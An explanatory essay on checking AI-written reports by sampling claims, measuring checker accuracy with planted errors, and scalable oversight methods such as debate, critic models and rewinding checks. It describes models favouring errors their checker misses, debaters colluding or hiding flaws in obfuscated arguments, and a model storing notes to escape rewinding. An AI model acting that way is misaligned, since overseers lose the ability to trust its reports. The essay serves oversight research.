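A reviewer with time to check 5 of the 40 claims in the market report might take the first five, or the five whose sources are easiest to open. Either way, her result depends on where the errors are. If the report has 2 false claims, both on page 30, checking page 1 will never find them. If she draws 5 claims at random, she will miss both errors 76% of the time, wherever they are. Because she knows that figure, she can work out how much finding no errors should change her view of the claims she didn't check.

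She should draw the claims to check only after the report is finished. Otherwise, whoever writes or revises it could take special care over those claims.

### Drawing at random

Auditors use the term *haphazard sampling* for picking items by hand while trying to favor none. This does not produce a random sample. Hall and colleagues (*Journal of Accountancy*, *Research Summary 22*, 2001) asked 142 accounting students to pick items this way from simulated inventory bins and a set of vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced what the students picked. Larger samples were just as skewed, although experts had recommended doubling the sample as a remedy. In three experiments reported in *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), samples that people picked from lists also differed from random ones. The article attributes this to people saving effort, trying to spread their picks and reacting to how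 the entries looked.

*AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, still allows haphazard selection if every item has a chance of being chosen. A reviewer checking an AI report has little reason to choose claims haphazardly, since they can number the claims and use a spreadsheet to pick some at random.

A numbered list contains only what the report mentions, so no sample from it can reveal an omission. The PCAOB says, for example, that an auditor looking for sales a company never recorded should sample shipping documents instead of recorded sales. Likewise, the reviewer could get a list of licensing rules from another source, draw a few at random and see whether the report covers them. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and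 gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were deletions of information from a paper.

### How many checks one report needs

The reviewer can start from the chance she will tolerate of missing every error in a faulty report, q₀. If the report has n claims and f of them are false, *More Claims, Less Evidence* gives the number of random checks as roughly

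b ≈ (n/f) × ln(1/q₀)

She can calculate q₀ from the predictive value she wants a pass to have. If she thinks the report is equally likely to be clean or faulty, a predictive value of 80% requires a q₀ of at most 25%, and 90% requires at most 11%. The table shows the exact number of checks needed when a faulty report has 2 false claims.

| Claims in the report | Checks for a predictive value of 80% | Checks for 90% |
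|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

The 5 checks she had time for raised the chance that her report was clean to only 57%. She would have to check half of the claims to reach 80% and about two-thirds to reach 90%, however long the report is.

The approximate formula works best when the checks cover a small share of the output. For a q₀ of 5% in the market report, it gives 60 checks, which is more than the number of claims in the report. The exact number is 31. For short outputs, b = n(1 − q₀^(1/f)) gives a closer estimate.

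The first formula depends only on the ratio n/f, so the number of checks barely grows with a report's length if longer reports have proportionally more errors.

### One report or the whole system

A reviewer can limit the error rate without finding every error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the reviewer needs about 3/r random checks with no errors, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. That means 60 clean checks for a limit of 5% and 300 for a limit of 1%. The PCAOB also gives the example of 60 clean items for a 5% limit, and according to its standard, population size has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small.

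A single AI report usually contains too few claims for sampling to save much work. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a report's 40 claims are false. To rule out 2 or more errors, she has to check 31 claims and find no errors, so she might as well check all 40.

Certifying the system that writes the reports takes far fewer checks per report than certifying each report separately, because a company can spread 60 checks over everything the system has produced. It learns the most from each check by drawing one claim from each of 60 reports. Errors cluster within reports, so several claims from the same report provide partly redundant evidence. If the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.09, showing that the average error rate is below 5% takes 70 claims, all found correct, when the company checks 5 per report, and 160 when it checks whole reports.

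A company that checks only one claim per report can't learn how much errors cluster within reports. Without knowing that, it can't tell how much a pass on 5 claims in a 40-claim report should raise its trust in the other 35. It needs to check at least two claims in some reports. Checking one claim in most reports and every claim in a few would let it estimate both the overall error rate and how much errors cluster.

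A good result for the system doesn't guarantee that any single report is correct, but it gives the reviewer a starting assumption about the next one.

### Errors that the checker misses

These sample sizes assume that the reviewer notices every false claim she examines. If she notices each one with probability s, the checker sensitivity, the chance of missing all f errors is about

(1 − s × b/n)^f

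If 2 of the market report's 40 claims are false and a reviewer checks 20, she misses both about 25% of the time even if she recognizes every false claim she examines. If she recognizes only 80% of them, she misses both 36% of the time, and the predictive value of a pass drops from 80% to 74%. Examining all 40 claims but recognizing only half of the false ones is no better than examining 20 perfectly. A reviewer who recognizes fewer than about 78% of errors can't bring the chance of missing both down to 5% even if she examines every claim. The PCAOB calls this *nonsampling risk* and warns that an auditor who doesn't recognize misstatements will miss them even if he examines every item.

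The formula assumes that misses are independent. If she overlooks one invented citation because it looks plausible, she will probably overlook a second for the same reason, so the chance of missing both is higher than the formula gives.

### Measuring the checker with planted errors

An organization can estimate s by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. It has to plant many to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. The organization also has to record the planted errors so that it can remove any she misses before someone uses the report.

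Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. The screener learns at once whether she caught the fake threat, and supervisors track the share she catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. The researchers then had 51 of its screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. After adjusting for oversampling missed threats, they found screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some inserted objects seemed to pass through other things in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as on top of a small purse.

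Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because such images are probably easier to spot than real threats. They still consider the rate suitable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test. It is therefore more useful for deciding who needs training than as an input to the formula for s. If a reviewer catches 88% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, her chance of missing both errors in a full check of the market report is 16%, not the 1.4% calculated from her rate on planted errors.

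The realism of the images also depended on where the software placed the threat. Screeners found a fault with 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, and with 8% of those that showed it inside a bag. Errors planted in an AI report may also look unrealistic, because a number changed by hand can clash with the text around it. Reusing errors that a full check caught in the same AI's earlier reports would probably be more realistic.

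Reviewers can also learn when a test is coming. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) normally ran them. When a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at several airports said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports sent no threat-image results to the national database in 2013, partly because the software didn't work on some new X-ray machines. It has since marked its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented.

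A single value of s can hide large differences between kinds of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and two open-weight models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of errors in either field. An organization that plants only blatant errors will overestimate its reviewers, human or AI. It should plant errors of each kind it worries about and calculate s separately for each.

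Planted errors can't show how often a checker raises false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured detection and false alarms separately for an AI checker of published papers. The study planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers to see how many the checker caught, and had people review the 316 problems it reported in unaltered papers to see how many were real. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors may also have reported many that did not exist.

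### Different kinds of claims

Suppose 6 of the 40 claims in the market report are conclusions. Five random checks have a 42% chance of including none of them, and finding that the figures are correct is weak evidence that the conclusions are. The reviewer can make sure some conclusions are checked by dividing the claims into groups and sampling from each, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. The PCAOB recommends it when the items within each group are alike, because it can reduce the total number of items to check.

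Errors in some claims would also do more harm than errors in others. An auditing standard requires auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement could by itself make the accounts misleading, and to sample from the rest. With 20 checks, the reviewer could verify all 6 conclusions and a random 14 of the other 34 claims. If the report's only error were in one of those 34, she would miss it 59% of the time, compared with 50% if she had drawn all 20 checks at random from the whole report. In return, she would have checked every conclusion directly and wouldn't need to infer anything about them from the figures.

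When harm varies more gradually, auditors can make an item's chance of selection proportional to its value. In *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*, Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues (2004) describe an auditor who samples 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million. An invoice for €5,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one for €500. Each sampled euro represents €10,000, and if all 100 are free of error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total error is at most three times that, or €30,000.

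The reviewer could weight each claim by the harm an error in it would cause, then sample claims in proportion to their weights, just as invoices can be sampled in proportion to their value. If an error in a conclusion were ten times as harmful as one in any other claim, the 6 conclusions would receive 64% of the draws instead of 15%. If the sample contained no errors, she could then put an upper limit on the total harm from errors instead of on their number. That limit would be only as reliable as the weights, which are her guesses, whereas an invoice's value is printed on it.

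She may also want to check claims that look wrong or that software has flagged. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels of review for research by AI agents: automated checks, human inspection of flagged items plus a random sample, and full review of high-stakes claims. Flags help people find errors, but the reviewer has to count flagged claims separately when she estimates how many errors remain. Suppose software flags 8 of the 40 claims. She checks all 8 and finds 4 errors, then checks a random 8 of the other 32 and finds 1. Each claim in the random sample represents 4 unflagged claims, so the report probably contained 4 + 4 = 8 errors. She has found 5, which leaves 3. If she pooled her 16 checks, she would estimate that the report had contained 12 or 13 errors. If she checked only the flagged claims, she could not estimate the number of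 errors in the other 32.

### When the sample contains an error

A reviewer who finds 1 false claim in 20 random checks will correct it, but she should also *project* it, which means using it to estimate the number of errors in the claims she did not check. If 20 claims remain unchecked, the one error suggests about one more among them. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of an account's 1,000 items, finds $3,000 in overstatements, and projects $60,000 for the whole account. He then compares the projection with the largest total error he can tolerate, leaving a margin in case the sample understates the error.

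Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, examined records of real audits by three large firms and found that auditors often did not project the errors in their samples to the whole account. The reason they documented most often was that the error was too small to matter. But a small error in a small sample can represent a large one in the account. These auditors also did not explicitly consider the risk that their sample was unrepresentative.

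Another reason is that the error seems to be a one-off. Auditors call treating an error this way *isolating* it. *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997) gave six examples of errors to 141 auditors from five of the then Big Six firms. Auditors with more experience of the task, and those from firms with more structured procedures, were more likely to project the errors than to isolate them. Practice may have improved since then. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) studied 160 samples from one large firm, taken after the US tightened its audit rules in 2002. The samples were larger than in earlier research, the accounts had fewer errors, and the auditors were better at evaluating the errors they found.

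Isolating an error can sound reasonable. In an example that Hendriks and colleagues analyzed for the Netherlands Court of Audit, an auditor will tolerate a total error of €40,000 in a €1 million account. He finds one error in a sample of 100 euros, which puts the upper limit for the total error at €47,500, so he can't approve the account. But the error involves staff costs and could not have occurred in the rest of the account, which covers materials. He therefore examines all €200,000 of staff costs and finds no errors beyond the original €5,000. He adds that €5,000 to the €30,000 limit for the clean part of the sample, gets €35,000 and approves the account.

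The procedure gives a bad account a second chance to pass, because even if the sample contains errors, the auditor may explain them away. The standard method limits the probability of wrongly approving an account to 5%. Hendriks and colleagues calculated this probability for an account with an error rate of 5% when the limit was 4%, using samples of about 120 and no corrections. It was 0.2% when the account had two groups of items and 59% when it had 17. If the auditor treated every error as unique, he would almost certainly approve accounts with error rates as high as 11%. Correcting errors helped, but when the auditor corrected every group in which he found an error and used the smallest permitted sample, the probability was still 11% to 18% in most cases.

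Burgstahler and Jiambalvo opposed isolation. They imagined an urn in which red balls represent errors, and an auditor who draws one red cube. He could assume that it is the only red cube, but he can seldom rule out red cones and discs that he hasn't drawn. Wheeler and colleagues defended isolation, replying that if such unusual errors are rare, leaving them out makes the estimate more accurate on average, though slightly too low. Hendriks and colleagues side with Burgstahler and Jiambalvo. An estimate that is usually close but tends to be low is a poor basis for approval, since the mistakes will mostly be approvals of bad accounts.

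Errors in AI reports are easy to treat as isolated because almost every one has its own explanation, such as a misread table or a confusion between two companies with similar names. Even after rechecking the related claims, the reviewer should still count the original error when she estimates how many remain in the rest of the report, because the next one may have a different explanation. Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB, lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not affect the rest. The reviewer can also guard against dismissing errors too easily by defining her groups of claims before she draws the sample, because afterwards she can always define a group small enough that the error seems confined to it.

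### Letting an AI check everything

An AI checker can examine every claim, but its verdicts may be wrong in a consistent direction. People are more accurate but can examine only a few. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two by using the human sample to correct the AI's average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. For an error rate, it amounts to

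estimate = λ × A + (H − λ × a)

Here A is the error rate, according to the AI, in the claims that only it checked. In the sample that both people and the AI checked, H is the error rate according to people, and a is the error rate according to the AI. λ (lambda) sets how much weight the AI's verdicts get.

Suppose a company has 50 reports with 2,000 claims in all. People check a random 200 and find that 10% are false. The AI rates 7% of the same 200 as false, so it misses some errors. It rates 8% of the other 1,800 as false. With λ at 1, the estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. This is higher than the 10% from people alone because the AI's higher rate outside the sample suggests that the sample had a slightly lower error rate than the rest.

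The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the AI is badly biased, because the same bias appears in A and a. A well-chosen λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human checks alone. If the AI's verdicts are useless, λ should be 0, which leaves only the human result. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise reduce to the ordinary ones when the AI's predictions carry no information.

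The savings in human checks are moderate unless the AI predicts people's verdicts well. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the gain became worthwhile when the correlation between the AI's verdicts and people's reached about 0.63 (a squared correlation of about 0.4). At that level, 200 human checks give about as precise an estimate as 300 would without the AI. People can also check more often where the AI is unsure. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling human labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the AI's prediction, then reweighting the results to keep the estimate precise.

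The method treats the human verdicts as correct. If people catch only 80% of the errors they examine, the estimate will be too low by about a fifth, no matter how well the AI performs. The method also estimates an average over many claims, so it is little help in certifying one report. With 5 human checks, one disagreement between the reviewer and the AI would move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

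### Checks as a training signal

Developers also use checks to train AI systems. The model produces an output, a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the checker examines only some parts, the developer has to decide how to score the others.

The simplest rule is to count unchecked parts as correct, as a company does when it accepts a report because its spot check found nothing wrong. If the checker examines a part with probability π and notices any error in it, making that part correct raises the expected score by only π. A part that nobody ever checks earns full marks whatever its quality, so training does not directly reward improving it.

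The developer can correct for this by dividing the credit for each checked part by its chance of being checked, and giving no credit for unchecked parts. Survey statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. In the following example, a report consists of one figure, which the checker examines 80% of the time, and one conclusion, which she examines 10% of the time.

| | Figure | Conclusion |
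|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check | 80% | 10% |
| Expected gain from getting it right, if unchecked parts count as correct | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted credit when she checks it and it is right | 1.25 | 10 |
| Expected gain from getting it right, with weighting | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the weighted credit for a correct part | 0.5 | 3 |

Under the simple rule, a model that can get only the figure or the conclusion right should choose the figure, which is worth eight times as much. With weighting, both are worth the same on average, and the developer could multiply the credit for the conclusion if it mattered more. But a correct conclusion now earns 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so training needs 36 times as many reports to measure its value as precisely as that of a correct figure.

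Deducting points for errors reduces this noise when the model is usually right. The model starts with 1 point for every part and loses 10 points for each false conclusion the checker finds. If the model gets 90% of conclusions right, its average score per conclusion is the same as with weighted credits, but the standard deviation is 1.0 instead of 2.9. This is close to prediction-powered inference, where the prediction is that every part is correct and the checks provide the correction. Using an AI checker's verdicts instead of that crude prediction might reduce the noise further.

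Weighting can't help with parts that have no chance of being checked, because they never produce a result to weight. It also can't correct for errors the checker misses. If she notices 90% of false figures but only 40% of bad inferences, the average penalty for a bad inference is less than half that for a false figure, even after weighting, and training will favor the mistakes she overlooks. The developer could also divide each penalty by her detection rate for that kind of error, but would need to estimate each rate separately, and planted errors provide only rough estimates.

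### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employees' pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for results on one task makes the worker put more effort into it, but also draws attention away from the others. In their example, supporters of tying teachers' pay to test scores expect teachers to teach harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Factory workers on piece rates may also produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

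The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for the worker's effort. This is the result most relevant to partial checks. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well. A fixed wage works in the model because people will do some work without extra pay, and a worker with no bonus for the measured task has no reason to neglect the unmeasured one.

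If the theory applies to AI, a developer who can verify figures but not conclusions should limit how strongly they reward accurate figures. Checking figures more thoroughly could even make the reports worse overall, if the model put more effort into the figures and less into interpreting them. Checking a few conclusions might then be more useful than checking many more figures, even though each conclusion takes longer to check.

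Unlike an employee, a model in training has no wage or leisure to trade against its work. Its tasks can still compete for training time or for space in the answer, but they may also help each other, since a model that reads sources more carefully should get both figures and conclusions right more often. METR's comparison of code tests with maintainers' judgments is consistent with either effect, since many code changes passed the tests but fell short on quality, yet newer models generally improved on both measures. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies what training rewards.

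Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. For the market report, a developer could train one model to extract figures, with a strong reward for accuracy, and a second to draw conclusions. Most of the human checks would go to the second model's work. The reviewer would then have less reason to treat correct figures as evidence for the conclusions, because the two would come from different models.

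## Can an oversight method make one checked part stand for the whole?

A random check is no more likely to land on the weakest part of a report than on any other part. Some methods of scalable oversight instead rely on someone who can find the weakest part and has a reason to point it out. If that part passes the check, the reviewer has better grounds for trusting the rest.

Suppose one of the market report's 40 claims is false, and the reviewer has time to check only one claim. If she picks at random, she has a 2.5% chance of picking the false one. Now suppose an AI critic reads the whole report and names the claim it rates most likely to be wrong. If the critic picks the false claim 80% of the time, and she confirms the fault in 90% of those cases, she catches the error 72% of the time. She would have to check 32 randomly chosen claims to do as well.

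The next table shows how a pass should change her beliefs. Before the check, she thinks the report is equally likely to be clean or to contain one false claim. She misses one fault in ten but never sees a fault that isn't there.

| | Before the check | After a random claim passes | After the critic's choice passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the report is clean | 50% | 51% | 78% |
| Chance that any one unchecked claim is false | 1.25% | 1.26% | 0.40% |
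| Chance that the checked claim is false | 1.25% | 0.13% | 6.25% |

If a reviewer checks the claim a critic chose and finds no fault, the risk of a fault in each unchecked claim falls by about two-thirds, which passing a randomly chosen claim can't achieve. The checked claim is then the most doubtful one in the report, because a good critic had a reason to pick it and the reviewer sometimes misses faults.

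### Debate

Debate gives the critic its motive by making two AI systems compete. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents take turns making short statements about a question, then a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's weakest statement. In theory, optimal play would let a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. She could settle only questions with a short proof that she can check if she judged answers directly.

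In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each image. Without debate, its accuracy was 59.4% with six pixels and 48.2% with four. When two agents, one defending the right digit and one a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Part of the gain may come from debate making the question easier, since the judge then had to choose between only two digits instead of ten.

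*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a debate could reduce the review of a large code change to one small check. One AI writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewing AI claims that a certain function returns a wrong value, and the coding AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing AI then disputes one step, which calls a software library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing AI replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

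In debate, the person accepts the unchecked parts because an opponent who would have gained by challenging them did not. That inference fails if the opponent can't find the fault or doesn't want to. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the correct answer, although oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of one model may overlook the same error, and two models with a shared aim could deliberately leave it unchallenged.

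Debaters also have to know more than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat judges who answered directly when the debaters lacked that advantage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compared debate with three other oversight games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate in that comparison for a given gap in ability, but that every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger.

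### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can build an argument in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had come up in practical debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. A debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent must choose one range to dispute, but choosing correctly is as hard as factoring the number, and no fast method for that is known. The opponent will therefore probably choose a range with no factor in it. The judge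 checks that range, finds the claim about it correct, and wrongly accepts that the number is prime.

An earlier form of debate avoids the problem by making the debater write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a code change, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works, which loses much of the benefit of focusing on one dispute.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the zooming but changes who chooses the disputed part:

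1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides that subclaim further.
4. They continue until the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores points if one of the estimator's probabilities is wrong in the direction the prover named, and the estimator loses the same number. Suppose the prover presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little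 by hiding the flaw, whereas in the older form of debate the opponent would have had to guess where it was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average against an estimator that uses somewhat more computing power. An honest prover can always win if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion should be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

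If two-thirds of published studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 40 of its steps to be right, ρ is 40. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of 3, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but about 1/2,600,000 if ρ is 40. A correct but delicate argument may therefore lose, so a failure in this protocol doesn't prove that the conclusion is false.

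The number of subclaims at each step, q, also has to be small, because the estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, as in the example above. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

### Critics that name an error

In a simpler arrangement, one AI criticizes another's work and a person decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. The critics also invented problems, so a person still had to check each criticism.

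A critic's hit rate may fall sharply when it tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the report. Errors that remain in a finished report are often ones the model missed while writing. Suppose a copy of that model finds 80% of planted errors but only 20% of those the model left in. The reviewer would then catch the false claim 18% of the time instead of 72%, and a pass would raise the chance that the report is clean to only 55%. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, every system missed the same seven deletions, so using a different company's model may not solve this.

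Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divide the critic's job in two. They consider a setting where AI systems produce more candidate proofs than experts can read, and only a few are valid. Their method, OSVerify, tries to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small share of the valid ones, such as 5%. It works in three steps:

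1. An *error proposer* looks for errors in the whole solution, then in two parts of it, then in smaller parts of those. It can see the full solution throughout. When it examines the whole, it can also report that something required is missing.
2. An *error validator* receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
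3. If enough of the 16 judgments call any one error serious, the method rejects the solution. Otherwise the solution goes to an expert.

The method depends on a named error being easier to check than a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When it judged whole solutions, it ranked a random invalid one as more doubtful than a random valid one about 68% of the time. When it judged named errors, it ranked a serious one above a minor or imaginary one about 90% of the time. A stronger AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were serious, so the 90% figure partly measures agreement between the two models.

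The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The comparison method is to ask the same model 16 times whether the whole solution is right.

| Set of problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
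| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, 46% fewer invalid solutions would reach the experts than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. These figures are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. But when they set it on 100 other valid solutions to Putnam problems, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting under the same rule rejected none of either.

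A pass from OSVerify mainly means that a solution is worth an expert's time. If 10% of candidate proofs are valid, only about 22% of those that pass would be valid at the trained validator's research-level rates. Experts would read 4.6 candidates for each valid one they found, compared with 7.1 under voting and 10 with no filter.

The validator also can't confirm an error that the proposer missed. Training the validator didn't improve results on Hard2Verify because the untrained version had already reached the limit of what the proposer found. More searching helps up to a point, but most of the gain from dividing solutions into smaller parts came by the second division.

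Some failures don't belong to any one part. Experts had checked 42 solutions in the Hard2Verify data step by step and marked every step correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found that 5 were invalid. Four contained a false step, but the fifth left out a required half of the argument, which fills a page in the official solution. The AI write-ups that Epoch examined were also misleading because of what they omitted, and a critic who looked only for false sentences would have missed the problem in both cases.

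Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived after revision. In another paper, it found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, had missed. This is one case, but it suggests that repeated reviews by similar models add less assurance than their number implies. The case studies do not report how many errors OSVerify missed, which a reader would need to know to decide how much to trust a paper it had passed.

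### Proofs that spread an error everywhere

In computer science, a *probabilistically checkable proof* makes random checks effective without a critic. The proof is rewritten so that an error anywhere affects a large share of the text. A checker who reads a few random places will probably see that something is wrong.

The rewriting uses error-correcting codes. Suppose a computer has 40 yes-or-no answers and records, for every possible group of them, whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing one answer changes the entry for every group that contains it, which is half of all the groups. Comparing 10 random entries from before and after the change would therefore reveal it 99.9% of the time, whereas comparing 10 of the 40 plain answers would reveal it 25% of the time. This code is too long for practical use, since 40 answers form about a trillion groups, but much shorter codes also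 spread errors widely.

The proof's format includes tests that let the checker tell from a few entries whether the record follows the rules of the computation, without a correct copy to compare it against. But this works only for steps that follow fixed rules. Nobody can derive last year's sales from rules, so someone has to look them up. If an AI invents a sales figure and then encodes its report correctly, the record will pass the check even though the report is false.

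Computer scientists call an outside source of answers, such as a database or human judgment, an *oracle*. Guan and colleagues explain that the classic results on proof systems don't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, and that efficient verification of such computations is impossible in general.

### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues avoid this limit by considering only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) had already used this condition to verify a result without assuming that any model was truthful, but its checker had to do much more work.

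Robustness makes a few random checks sufficient for a simple reason. To reach a wrong result, the AI has to misstate more than a fraction ε of the answers, so there are many false ones to find. The procedure has three steps:

1. The AI records every oracle answer it used and every step of its computation, and encodes the record so that any error spreads.
2. The checker reads a few entries to test whether the record follows the rules and leads to the stated result.
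3. The checker picks about 1.8/ε of the recorded oracle answers at random and asks the oracle the same questions. One mismatch is enough to reject the result.

If ε is 10%, the checker needs 18 oracle answers, whether the computation used a thousand or a billion. A correct result from an honest AI always passes, while a wrong result passes with a probability of at most one in three, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. Repeating the procedure 26 times lowers that probability to less than one in a trillion.

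The AI could still cheat by adjusting its record to suit each question. Older methods prevent this with cryptography or by questioning two systems that can't communicate. Guan and colleagues instead rely on the overseer's control of the computer that runs the model. The checker saves the model's state just after it has fixed its record, and restores that state before each question, so the model answers each one with no memory of the others. This protection fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

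An experiment measured how much work the method takes, using as the oracle a classifier that sees six random pixels of a digit. The computation queried the classifier on many such views of one image and reported whether a majority supported a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 67 million, and ε was about 0.3 throughout. At every size, the checker needed only 74 to 80 oracle answers for an error probability of about one in a trillion. Compared with running the whole computation at the largest size, checking took about an eighth of the time, while the AI's side took about 60 times as long.

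The experiment is a proof of concept for an easy case. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images on which the votes were not close. They note that anyone could estimate a majority without an AI by sampling about as many views directly. The method would become useful for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers, but they haven't tested it on those.

Robustness is still a useful idea for the market report, even though nobody can encode it in this way. Suppose the report's recommendation would stand if any 8 of its 40 claims were false. A wrong recommendation then requires at least 9 false claims, and 5 random checks have a 74% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one claim is false, the same 5 checks have a 12.5% chance of finding it. So if all 5 claims pass, the reviewer has fairly good evidence for the recommendation but very weak evidence that every claim is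 right. She also has to check that the recommendation follows from the claims, because no code tests that step for her. If one figure could overturn the recommendation, she should check that figure.

### Can people judge the part they are given?

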